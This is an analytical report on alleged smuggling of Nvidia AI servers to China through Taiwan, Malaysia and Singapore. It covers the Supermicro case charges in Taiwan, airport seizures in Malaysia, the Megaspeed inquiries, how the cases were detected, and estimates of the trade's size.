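Supermicro delivered the order in three parts. The first was two servers, which Flying Tiger had trouble selling because its original customer could not pay. Lu allegedly found a Chinese buyer to replace that customer.

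The second delivery, of 64 servers, involved more people. Supermicro's Wang allegedly mentioned the servers to the head of Long Wins, who passed details of another Chinese buyer to Lu. Wang also allegedly hinted to Lin that he knew where Lin's order was going. According to Wang, Lin gave him a share of the profits so that he would not expose the scheme. If so, someone at Supermicro did notice the diversion and used that knowledge to profit from it.

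Of the 66 servers in the first two deliveries, 50 travelled through Indonesia and 16 went straight to China. Eight of the 64 servers in the third delivery went through Japan and Hong Kong. The direct shipments are a little surprising, although the main people to deceive were at Nvidia and Supermicro and would not normally see a Taiwanese export declaration. The Indonesian route may have been meant to hide the destination from American investigators, or it may have suited one of the buyers.

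The Chen who is wanted allegedly made US$21.2 million from the 74 servers. Focus Taiwan calls this "illicit proceeds", while 王 calls it profit. It comes to about $287,000 per server, well below the roughly $450,000 that even a server with the older B200 chips might cost, so it is more likely profit. If so, the mark-up was around half the purchase price or more.

### How the authorities found it

Taiwan's coast guard, which investigates smuggling as well as patrolling the sea, uncovered the case. SETN reports that the case grew out of a drug investigation but does not explain how that investigation led to the servers.

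Customs officers stopped the 56 servers on their way to a company in Japan after noticing irregularities, according to Lee and Blanchard. The Japanese company may have been the cut-out that Flying Tiger allegedly controlled, but prosecutors have not publicly said so or explained what the irregularities were. The discrepancy could have been in the goods' description, value or stated origin. Customs may also have looked closely because coast guard investigators had asked them to.

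The shipment itself would have looked ordinary, since Taiwan makes a large share of the world's AI servers and routinely exports some to Japan. The alleged lie was that these servers would stay in Taiwan, and Supermicro and Nvidia held the documents containing that claim. A customs officer who saw the end-user statement, or a Supermicro employee who saw the export declaration, could have spotted the contradiction at once. There is no public indication that Supermicro or Nvidia reported the order.

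By the time anyone intervened, 74 servers had already left Taiwan. The seizure is evidence that customs can stop a shipment once something draws attention to it, but it gives little indication of how often that happens.

Prosecutors made the case public in May 2026, when they asked a court to detain three people. Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026) called the case Taiwan's first crackdown on semiconductor smuggling. On 29 June, investigators led by prosecutors searched 12 places, including Albatron, Chief Telecom and Supermicro's Taiwan branch, according to TechNews' *檢調擴大偵辦 AI 伺服器走私中港澳案，搜索青雲、是方與美超微台灣分公司* (2026). *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人* (王, 2026) reported that they questioned six people and that prosecutors sought to detain three of them.

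Supermicro denied that any government agency had searched its Taiwan office and described the week's events as part of its continuing cooperation, according to TechNews' *輝達晶片伺服器銷中案，美超微：台灣辦公室未被搜索* (2026). The disagreement may only be about what counts as a search, for instance if staff handed over files when investigators arrived, but neither side has clarified this.

Investigators reached Nvidia last. AsiaOne's *Taiwan detains Nvidia employee in Super Micro probe, Taiwan media says* (2026) reports that they searched Chang's home and workplace on 24 July and then detained him. By then, seven suspects were in custody, according to Taipei Times' *Nvidia employee detained over chip smuggling probe*.

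### Why the charges are breach of trust and forgery

Prosecutors accuse the defendants of "illegally exporting" servers but did not charge anyone with an export offence. Mills explains that breaking American chip controls is not itself a crime in Taiwan, and 何 says sending these servers to China did not directly break Taiwanese law.

Taiwan's trade law broadly supports this, though it does include criminal export controls. Under the Foreign Trade Act, a person who sends listed "strategic high-tech commodities" to a restricted area without permission can face up to five years in prison. Unlicensed exports to other places generally lead to administrative fines. For most goods with both civilian and military uses, Taiwan follows the European Union's list, which The Next Web says does not cover this trade.

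This is probably because the European list judges a computer mainly by its speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations. The B300 is slow at this because Nvidia designed it for the much shorter numbers that AI models use. China has also been treated as a restricted area only for certain chip-making equipment. A B300 server could therefore leave Taiwan without a special permit, even though it is among the computers that American rules control most tightly.

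The nine defendants face these charges:

| Charge | Defendants | Maximum prison term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of trust | All except Ho | 5 years |
| Forgery | All except Ho | 5 years for forging a private document, less for some related offences |
| Aggravated breach of trust under the Securities and Exchange Act | Lin, Lu and Ho | Normally 10 years |

Press accounts don't give the number of counts against each person or the exact articles of the Criminal Code. The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026) calls the third charge embezzlement. The law punishes managers of public companies both for taking company assets and for betraying their duties, which may explain why translations of the charge differ.

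That third charge concerns about NT$39 million (a little over US$1.2 million) that allegedly left Albatron through Ho's four false invoices. It carries a minimum sentence of three years, which makes the heaviest penalty in the case one for cheating Albatron's shareholders rather than for anything related to China.

Breach of trust suits insiders because it applies to someone who manages another party's affairs, violates their duty to that party for improper gain or to cause harm, and damages the party's property or interests. Chang owed such a duty to Nvidia, and the two sales managers owed one to Supermicro. Flying Tiger's president owed neither company such a duty, but Taiwanese law allows a court to convict an outsider who joins in an insider's offence.

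Proving damage may be harder. Supermicro presumably received its price for the 130 servers, and Nvidia had already sold the chips. Prosecutors say the defendants increased the companies' compliance costs and hurt Taiwan's image. The compliance costs could count as damage to the companies, but a defence lawyer would ask how much of the increase came from this order. Harm to Taiwan's image is not a loss to Nvidia or Supermicro. Singapore's prosecutors avoid this problem because their fraud offence does not require harm. The forgery charges depend less on the companies' losses, so they may be more likely to succeed.

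### What the defendants and companies say

Lu and Ho have confessed and cooperated, according to 王, and prosecutors asked the court to be lenient with both. Lu's confession could be very important because he allegedly dealt with the Chinese buyers and worked with the Supermicro staff. Taiwanese courts cannot convict on a confession alone, so prosecutors still need documents or other evidence to support it. It is unclear how much Lu can say about Chang.

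Chang has not confessed, and his own account is not public. Prosecutors say he gave evasive answers about the order and tried to shift the blame. They asked for the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others.

何 reported that Supermicro has dismissed the employees involved, and that the company says it is cooperating and is not a target. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier urged Supermicro to improve its compliance, but prosecutors now say the decisive false assurance came from inside Nvidia.

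Nvidia said in August that it would work with Taiwan's authorities "to help them resolve" the allegations, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*. *Nvidia pressed Taiwan over indicted manager* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had privately told Taiwanese officials it disagreed with the charges against Chang and asked TSMC for advice, which TSMC declined to give. The Keelung prosecutors said they knew nothing about the approach, according to 三立新聞網's *高階AI晶片外流中國！台籍資深經理被收押 輝達被爆曾求助台灣官員*.

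Nvidia's objection is unusual because the company would ordinarily be a victim of the offence. Prosecutors don't need its consent to continue, but a judge might be less likely to find that Chang betrayed his employer if the employer denies it. Nvidia may have records showing that Chang did his job. It also has an interest in his acquittal, because it said after the Thai case that its due diligence works well.

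No trial hearing, plea in court or verdict is publicly known as of early December 2026.

### Cooperation with American investigators

何 describes the case as an independent Taiwanese investigation that followed the New York arrests in March, and says Taiwan and the United States work closely to keep Nvidia's chips from China. Neither government has publicly identified any evidence supplied by American agents. The case reportedly began with a drug inquiry, which, if correct, suggests that Taiwan did not need an American tip to start it.

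Most of the evidence was also within Taiwan's reach, including the suspects, the data centre and the seized servers. Emails stored at Nvidia's or Supermicro's headquarters in California may be an exception. The companies could hand those over voluntarily, or Taiwan could request them under its 2002 mutual legal assistance agreement with the United States.

American prosecutors could bring their own case, but they have announced no charges over the 130 servers. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan, so they would have trouble getting defendants from there. Taiwan's narrower charges may be the only ones that most of these people face.

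## Malaysia's seizures and the Megaspeed inquiries

In the ALX, Tampa, Earthmade and Aperia cases, servers or chips allegedly went to or through Malaysia. Malaysia has no publicly known prosecution over AI chips, but it has required permits for chips leaving the country, seized servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport and opened several inquiries. One inquiry concerns Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of a Singapore cloud company called Megaspeed. The United States and Singapore are also investigating Megaspeed. The two companies are suspected of diverting chips, but none of the three countries has announced a charge against either.

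### A permit to leave, but none to enter

In July 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) began requiring a permit for high-performance AI chips of US origin leaving the country. According to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), the rule covers transit and transshipment as well as exports, so even servers that are only transferred between planes in Kuala Lumpur need a permit.

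The legal basis is the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which Malaysia passed some years after a local factory had made centrifuge parts for the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan. The Act has a list of controlled goods, but AI chips were not on it. MITI therefore relied on section 12, a "catch-all" clause for unlisted goods. An exporter who knows or reasonably suspects that such goods will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them. The Act's penalties depend on the offence and the offender's intent, and can include long prison terms and fines of millions of ringgit. (A million ringgit is about US$240,000.)

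The phrase "of US origin" is a somewhat awkward description of Nvidia's chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Customs has applied the rule to servers that arrived from another Asian country, so officials evidently don't limit it to goods shipped from the United States. If a case came to trial, a court might have to decide what the phrase means.

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, as Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, and data centres do not have to disclose their end users. A company can therefore import hundreds of servers without telling the government who will use them. Customs should have an import declaration, but if the same servers leave the country declared as "computer components", nothing in the export records will look wrong.

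Nvidia requires more of its cloud partners than Malaysia does. According to Teoh, it requires some information about their customers and limits Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. Chinese demand accounts for about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to industry estimates. Data centres made up 43.9 per cent of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, which may help explain why the government controlled exports but not imports. Since November 2026, most such imports have needed an American licence.

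### Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Malaysian customs announced one seizure in June 2026 and another in October. The details below come mostly from The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) and AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026).

| | June seizure | October seizure |
| --- | --- | --- |
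| Inspection | 5 June | 15 October |
| Announcement | 26 June | 28 October |
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Value | 52.9 million ringgit (about US$13 million) | 49.5 million ringgit (about US$12 million) |
| Average per server | About US$180,000 | About US$400,000 |
| False description | "Computer components" | "Electronic components" |
| Origin | Undisclosed | An unnamed Asian country |
| Destination | An unnamed Asian country | Another unnamed Asian country |
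| Reported arrests or charges | None | None |

Both shipments were in the airport's free commercial zone, where goods can be held for an onward flight free of import duty. The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026) confirms that the June servers lacked the necessary permits.

Officials did not disclose what prompted either inspection. Officers may have had a tip, picked out the shipments from the paperwork, or opened them in a routine check. Customs also has a separate reason to inspect computer equipment, because smugglers hide drugs in it. On 10 June, five days after finding the servers, the airport's officers seized vape cartridges concealed in the casings of computer processors, and tests found methamphetamine in the liquid. By October, officers could also draw on the earlier server case, which involved a similar false description and the same free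 zone.

The airport's customs directors withheld the makes of the chips and the names of the companies involved, citing ongoing investigations. They did not publicly identify China as the destination. The prices are weak evidence of what the hardware was. An average of US$400,000 is plausible for a server with eight B200s, while US$180,000 is well below what Earthmade allegedly paid for H100 machines. The June servers may have been older or had fewer chips. Customs may also have based one value on an invoice and the other on a market price.

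Customs said a syndicate was using Malaysia as a transit stop so that the goods would face no restrictions on their way to the next country. Exporters could presumably name Malaysia on the paperwork at the point of origin, where the true destination might have raised questions. Officials linked the October shipment to the June one and to a syndicate behind at least five cases, with seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit in total. The two announced seizures alone add up to 102.4 million ringgit, so if both are among the five, either the other three were probably small or the actual total was well above 100 million. Customs gave no details of the other cases, and no court has examined whether one group was behind them all.

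The permit rule makes this kind of inspection more useful. In the Earthmade case, opening the crates in Los Angeles would have revealed nothing wrong. An exporter moving the same servers through Kuala Lumpur now has to get a permit or lie about the contents, and an officer can discover that lie by opening the servers. Customs could then seize the goods without knowing the real buyer.

### Seizures without a known prosecution

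After each seizure, customs called in a Malaysian company that had facilitated the shipment to help with the investigation. That does not make either company a suspect. A freight company may have received sealed boxes with a false description and passed that description on in good faith, and the people who knew what was inside may never have been in Malaysia.

Seizing servers worth US$12 million or US$13 million hurts a smuggler, and the authorities can do it without proving anyone's state of mind. But the organisers remain free to try again, as the syndicate allegedly did, and the loss would be minor for a network as large as the one alleged in the Supermicro case.

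In 2025 Malaysia also investigated reports that a Chinese company in the country was using data-centre servers with Nvidia chips to develop AI. It found no evidence of illicit trade, which is unsurprising because renting chips to Chinese companies was mostly lawful at the time.

Home minister Saifuddin Nasution Ismail said in November 2026 that police had been conducting a separate inquiry into alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026). He declined to say whether they had found evidence for the allegations.

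At least one server seems to have reached China through Malaysia. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reported that a spokesperson for Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said the machine had originally gone to Malaysia. This is better evidence of diversion than a suspicious shipment at an airport, because it connects a delivery in Malaysia to a machine in China. It doesn't show who moved the server or whether the server left before Malaysia required a permit. Nobody has publicly connected the server to Megaspeed.

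### What investigators suspect Megaspeed of

Megaspeed rents out computing power from Nvidia chips. It came to public attention in October 2025, when news organisations reported that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips. It drew attention again in November 2026 after reports of a relationship between its former chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

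Helping Chinese customers obtain chips could mean sending servers on to China, or only renting out computing power on servers that stayed in Malaysia. Renting was probably lawful, but if Megaspeed had a Chinese parent company, its suppliers needed a licence in either case.

It is reasonable to ask who owns Megaspeed, because it separated from 7Road, a Chinese games company, in 2023. The American blacklist still includes "7Road International" as an alias for two Megaspeed companies. The former connection does not establish that a Chinese company controlled Megaspeed when it bought the chips.

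Megaspeed describes its business as "legitimate and lawful", according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). It says Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025.

### Two investigations that met in June 2025

The American inquiry is the older one. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November 2026 that Commerce opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring possible chip diversion. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month.

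Singapore's police and customs opened a separate investigation in February 2025 into several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. The raids in the Aperia case took place the same month.

The two inquiries came into contact on 24 June 2025, when BIS officers visited Megaspeed for an end-use check. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, Singapore learned from this visit that the United States was interested in the company. The American inquiry had by then been running for at least six months. Singapore calls the visit a voluntary check, while the American statement describes it as an "enforcement action" carried out with Singaporean officers. BIS needed Megaspeed's consent, but Singapore's police could interview Huang that day and impound her passport.

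In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, which is not a conviction, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. She left on 26 February. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

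After the June check, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, summarises reports in the *New York Times* and Bloomberg that Commerce's work stalled after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted investigators in August 2025. 吳 presents the departments' joint statement as a rebuttal. In it, the departments say they are correcting inaccurate reports, but they don't mention Teter, deny a pause or date anything after June 2025. The case could have moved to prosecutors and also stalled for a time.

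### Who asked whom for information

Singapore's statement of 12 November 2026 was unusually blunt about the United States. The police wanted information about Supermicro for their investigation, but the company cooperated only to a limited extent, so police and prosecutors raised the problem with American officials on 7 July 2025. From September they repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for the information. The Ministry of Home Affairs said that Singapore had still received "limited information or assistance" about the company.

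Supermicro's files are important because Singapore's fraud offence depends on what a buyer told the supplier, and the supplier normally keeps the order forms and end-user statements. Without these records, the police would have to rely on whatever copies the buyers kept. The ministry did not cite the missing records as a reason for the decision about Huang, but they might have helped investigators establish who made which declaration.

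The American statement came four days later and did not mention Supermicro or Singapore's requests. Prosecutors in New York were preparing a trial over sales of Supermicro servers to another buyer, which may have been a legitimate reason to withhold material, but they have not publicly given that explanation. Singapore has not disclosed whether it used mutual legal assistance or relied on meetings and less formal requests.

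*Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that officials from the two countries had meanwhile discussed Megaspeed in Washington and agreed to keep talking. Asked on 24 November whether the Americans had done enough to help, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, replied that "not all of it was forthcoming". *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026) also quotes him on a planned information-sharing mechanism that the United States could use to enforce its own controls. He said Singapore did not have full information on where the chips had ended up.

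Malaysia could supply some of that information, because the servers went there from Singapore. But its trade minister, Johari Ghani, said on 10 November that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because Malaysia had neither "credible evidence" nor a formal request from a foreign authority. That is a weak reason not to investigate, since Malaysia's own customs records could show whether the servers left.

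By 13 November the government's position had changed. MITI said it was working with customs to determine whether chips imported into Malaysia had left again and, if so, whether lawfully. It denied having cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and said its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were part of regular monitoring. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved chips out of Malaysia. He offered to cooperate with a formal request, as did Johari (The Star, *Malaysia open to formal request to probe Speedmatrix, says Johari*, 2026).

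Anwar also said that neither Singapore nor the United States had made such a request. This seems to conflict with Singapore's statement that it sought information from the United States "and other destination jurisdictions", since Malaysia is the only destination named there. Singapore's police may have asked their Malaysian counterparts informally, or Anwar may have meant only requests about Megaspeed. The police inquiry that began in April 2025 is also hard to reconcile with Johari's remark, unless the inquiry did not cover Speedmatrix or his ministry did not know that it did.

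The United States could compel Supermicro and Nvidia to produce sales records, Singapore could question Megaspeed's officers, and Malaysia could trace the servers after they arrived. More than a year after the June 2025 check, the three governments were still negotiating how to combine their evidence.

### Site visits and a promised census

No official statement includes a count of Megaspeed's chips. The BIS officers may have counted them during their June 2025 check, but published accounts give the location only as "at Megaspeed". If the officers visited only the company's Singapore office, they would have seen documents and the chief executive but not the servers, which had gone to Malaysia.

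When the American inquiry became public in October 2025, Nvidia said that it had visited several Megaspeed sites and had no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products. It had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier. Although a supplier can suspend a customer without concluding that the customer is guilty, the "no sell" decision makes Nvidia's reassurance look less complete. A visit can show that a data centre is real and busy, but ruling out diversion requires counting every chip the company bought.

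The landlords' records could help with such a count. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported that Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts from DayOne, a data-centre operator based in Singapore. If that figure excludes cooling, it could power roughly 1,800 eight-chip H100 servers, or some 14,000 chips, at about 10 kilowatts per server. A lease shows only the capacity available, so the electricity bills would give a better idea of how much equipment was running. They would also be harder for a tenant to fake than an inventory.

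In November 2026, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). No results are public yet.

If the lawyers base their census on Megaspeed's own inventory, they may find every chip listed and still miss those the company never recorded. They would do better to start from Nvidia's and the server makers' sales records, including purchases through intermediaries, and account for each serial number. They should also switch the machines on and read the chips' identities electronically, because the alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case suggests that stickers are weak evidence. Even then, they would need sales and shipping records to explain any missing chips, since Megaspeed could have sold some lawfully.

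On 30 November, Malaysia's government also urged Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed, as reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026). Because Malaysia had not required importers to obtain licences or data centres to identify their users, it had to ask an American company for information it could have collected itself.

### A blacklist without a charge

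On 23 November the US Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, with a presumption that officials will refuse any licence to supply them. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason as a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. The rule contains no finding that any diversion took place. A committee of government departments can list a company on this basis without a court hearing, and the company can ask the committee to reconsider.

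Even so, the listing had quick commercial effects. According to Malaysiakini, DayOne began contacting its lenders the day after the announcement to tell them it was ending its contract with Speedmatrix. Banks were already nervous. One investment banker told Teoh that no lender would deal with a company once the United States had begun investigating it, and banking executives said about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres were on hold.

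DayOne's decision could complicate the lawyers' count of the servers. If Speedmatrix leaves the site, any servers it has there will have to be moved, possibly before the count is finished. Taking the American chips in those servers out of Malaysia would require a permit.

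## How the diversions were detected, and how many were missed

Three governments have suspicions about Megaspeed, but none has charged it, so counts of prosecutions omit it. The eight sets of charges filed so far better show how a suspicion becomes a case. In five of them, prosecutors have not disclosed what first drew their attention, so the table gives the earliest public sign.

| Case | First known trigger | Evidence that carried the charge | Months from first alleged diversion to first charge | Goods stopped? |
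| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALX | Not disclosed; earliest sign is a failed check on a Singapore customer | Shipping records, payments from China, phone messages | 34 | None known |
| Earthmade | Not disclosed; earliest sign is an email to a Malaysian official | That email, order papers, bank transfers | 33 to 44 | None known |
| Tampa | Not disclosed | Wire transfers, allegedly fake contracts, text messages | 13 | Two of four exports |
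| Houston | Not disclosed; earliest sign is the stop in Atlanta | Hsu's plea, undercover observation, group chats, an employee's help | About 6, to Hsu's arrest | Yes, in part |
| Thai purchase | Anonymous email to BIS, reports by suppliers, or both | Group chat on a phone, emails, signed certificates | Nothing diverted; 29 from the first order | Yes, suppliers refused to sell |
| Supermicro | Not disclosed; earliest sign is the company's own audit | Encrypted messages, camera footage, later Sun's plea | 11 from the first dated shipments, up to 26 from the first purchases | Held for a time, then released |
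| Singapore | Anonymous tip | Statements to suppliers; most evidence unpublished | 15 from the first alleged lie | No, servers had left for Malaysia |
| Taiwan | Reportedly a drug investigation, then customs irregularities | An email to Nvidia, two confessions, seized servers | At most 13 | 56 of 130 servers |

The delays are only roughly comparable because some indictments give the date of a shipment and others give only the year a conspiracy began. In the Houston case, the delay runs from Hsu's first export in November 2024, but prosecutors say the wider conspiracy began a year earlier.

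### What started the cases

Informants seem to have started two of the three cases with a known trigger. The third, in Taiwan, reportedly came out of an inquiry into something else. Three cases are too few to show that informants are the best way to detect smuggling, and the sample is probably skewed toward them. A government can mention an anonymous tip without revealing its methods, but American law forbids banks and officials from revealing that a bank has reported a customer as suspicious, and intelligence agencies do not publicize what they intercept. If a bank report started the Tampa case, the public may never learn of it.

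End-use checks have a weaker record than their role in the export control system suggests. The check in Singapore may not have started the ALX case, and the officer who checked Supermicro's big customer in December 2025 may have been fooled. Nobody has publicly shown that a routine check, made without prior suspicion, led to any of the eight prosecutions.

No publicly known case began with someone finding a chip in China and tracing it back. The closest example is the Gigabyte hardware found in Shanghai, which has led to no known charges.

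American officers need the Chinese government's agreement to visit a site in China, and a company running smuggled servers has no reason to invite them. As a result, where prosecutors allege that goods reached China, the public evidence consists of paperwork, payments or someone's statement. No investigator is known to have counted the machines there, which affects every figure below.

### From suspicion to proof

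The first warning signs in these cases are mostly mismatches between records. For example, a customer isn't at its listed address, a freight forwarder appears as the final recipient, or a site has too little electricity for the servers it supposedly holds. An analyst can find such mismatches easily. They show that somebody gave false information, but usually not who knew it was false or where the goods went.

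Evidence of the defendants' knowledge came from other sources. Agents found messages on phones in the ALX and Thai cases, and prosecutors in Tampa quoted text messages. In Houston and Taiwan, participants confessed. Singapore is the exception. Lying to the supplier is itself the offence there, so the order form that raises suspicion can also be the main evidence, though prosecutors must still prove dishonesty.

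Prosecutors in the Supermicro case can now call on an inside witness. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that a plea agreement dated 12 November 2026 requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Sun had pleaded guilty five weeks before that date, so the agreement may be a revised or newly filed version. The article also gives 3 May 2027 as Liaw's next court date, so his trial may have been postponed again from March.

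Charges came fastest where the authorities had seized goods. The Houston case took about six months, and the Tampa and Taiwan cases took about 13. ALX and Earthmade, where no seizure is known, took around three years. One explanation is that seized goods create urgency and give agents something to show the people they question. Early discovery might also explain the pattern, because agents who discover a scheme early can still find goods in a warehouse, while those who discover it late find only old invoices. Eight cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and the Thai case fits neither very well, because the suppliers stopped the sale at once and the charges still took more than two years.

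### A ruling that excluded evidence

EconoTimes wrote on 1 December 2026 that the records of five American cases included "one decision excluding key evidence". It did not name the case or the judge, describe the evidence, or give the reason for excluding it, so the ruling cannot be confidently matched to a case.

It isn't even clear which five cases the article covers. Its count of 14 defendants fits the two Los Angeles cases, Tampa, Houston and Supermicro if Hsu's company counts as a defendant. It fits equally well if the company doesn't count and the Thai case replaces ALX.

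The Houston case is the most likely candidate, because it was the closest to trial and the lawyers were already disputing evidence. Judge Kenneth Hoyt had ordered the Justice Department to hand over internal White House communications about Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell chips to approved Chinese customers. He withdrew that order on 15 June 2026, in a paragraph at the end of another order that also delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

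That was a ruling on discovery, or what the prosecution must give the defence before trial. What evidence the jury may hear is a separate decision, but the two could be connected. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export control cases at the Justice Department, told Bloomberg Tax (*Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*) that prosecutors might need to call a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain that the president's comments had not changed the policy at the time. They could avoid calling that witness if the judge excluded the whole subject from the trial.

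So the excluded evidence may have belonged to the defence. The ruling helped the prosecutors if it excluded material about Trump's policy, but hurt them if it excluded messages or a seized phone. How much it hurt them would depend on the judge's reason for excluding the evidence. A judge who finds a search unlawful generally bars the use of the results only against the person whose rights the search violated. A judge who finds that an email is hearsay may still let its author testify about the same facts. Federal prosecutors can also appeal against many exclusion orders before trial.

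None of this would undo a guilty plea already entered, but it does mean that a jury may not see some of the evidence in a complaint. The cases rely heavily on private messages, most of which have not yet been challenged in open court.

### Investigations that began and then stalled

A scheme can escape prosecution even after officials notice it. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes a CBS News report that dozens of Commerce Department investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025. One former official said that "cases died inside Commerce". Investigators reportedly began passing cases to the FBI out of frustration with interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others.

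In an earlier report, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former officials described "chaos," micromanagement and failures to act on evidence. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) gives an example from the Megaspeed inquiry. After Nvidia's lawyer called Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, investigators had to clear any contact with Nvidia through him. Commerce has not said who gave that order.

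These accounts come mostly from former staff, some of whom may have left on bad terms. Restricting contact with a company can also have an ordinary purpose, such as preventing several teams from sending it conflicting requests. But Nvidia's sales records are among the best evidence for investigators, and a rule that slows requests for them would slow the cases that depend on them.

There are six publicly known American prosecutions over AI chip smuggling. If Commerce really had dozens of other investigations open in 2025, those prosecutions cover a small part of what officials already suspected, and there may have been other schemes they didn't know about. Some of the investigations would have ended without charges because the suspicion was wrong or the evidence was thin. Others may now be with the FBI and could still produce indictments.

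### Why the $974 million total is not a total

In late November 2026 Dennis (2026), in *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China*, added up the sums in four American cases and arrived at roughly $974 million in diverted chips and servers. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, repeated the figure as the value that the cases trace to buyers in China. A note under Dennis's chart concedes that the four amounts measure slightly different things. "Slightly" is generous:

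- The $510 million in the Supermicro case covers American-assembled servers over about three weeks of an alleged scheme that ran for much longer.
- The $300 million in the Earthmade case is the alleged value of everything the company smuggled.
- The $160 million in the Houston case is what Hsu agreed to buy. Prosecutors think only about $50 million worth reached China.
- The $3.9 million in the Tampa case is the money the group received, not the value of the chips it ordered.

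The total is therefore too high for Houston and probably much too low for Supermicro, and it leaves out ALX. Adding the $170 million Thai order would make it less accurate, since no server in that case left the supplier.

Counting chips is a little better than counting dollars, because chip counts can be compared with outside estimates. The narrow column below includes only goods whose shipment prosecutors describe fairly specifically. The wide column assumes that the larger sums are right and that everything Supermicro's customer bought went to China. Where only a dollar figure is available, the counts assume eight chips per server and a price of $281,000 per server, which is what Earthmade allegedly paid. The narrow Supermicro figure instead assumes $450,000 per server, the price for one with B200s.

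| Case | Chips, narrow count | Chips, wide count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALX | 200 | 800 |
| Earthmade | 220 | 8,500 |
| Tampa | 400 | 400 |
| Houston | 480 | 2,200 |
| Thai purchase | 0 | 0 |
| Supermicro | 9,000 | 71,000 |
| Singapore | 0 | 11,100 |
| Taiwan | 590 | 590 |
| Total | About 11,000 | About 95,000 |

The narrow count is 27 servers for Earthmade, from a single order, and 60 baseboards for Houston, from Hsu's first order. It is zero for Singapore because no official there has confirmed that the servers went beyond Malaysia. The wide count for Singapore is the original US$390 million converted into servers, assuming all of them reached China.

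The prosecutors' figures for what was diverted imply a total of 21,000 to 26,000 chips, without any assumption about the rest of the $2.5 billion. This is probably the most sensible single range, though almost all of it remains an allegation. It also counts every chip equally, even though one B200 has about seven times the processing performance of one of the A100s from Tampa by the measure in the export rules.

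The Supermicro case makes up most of either total. Without it, the narrow count would fall below 2,000 and the wide one to about 24,000. In February 2026, a month before that indictment, the same exercise would have made the known trade look quite small. Another indictment of that size could change the totals substantially again.

### Estimates of the whole trade

The best-known independent estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Grunewald also questioned Lenovo's checks in the Houston case.

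The very wide range is justified because nobody can sample smuggled chips directly. Anyone estimating the total has to start from the deals and offers that come to light, estimate the size of each, and then judge how many never surface. That last step affects the total most and has the least evidence behind it. Sellers may exaggerate their stock to attract buyers, and several brokers may offer the same servers, which would make an estimate too high. Large private deals that never reach an open market would make it too low.

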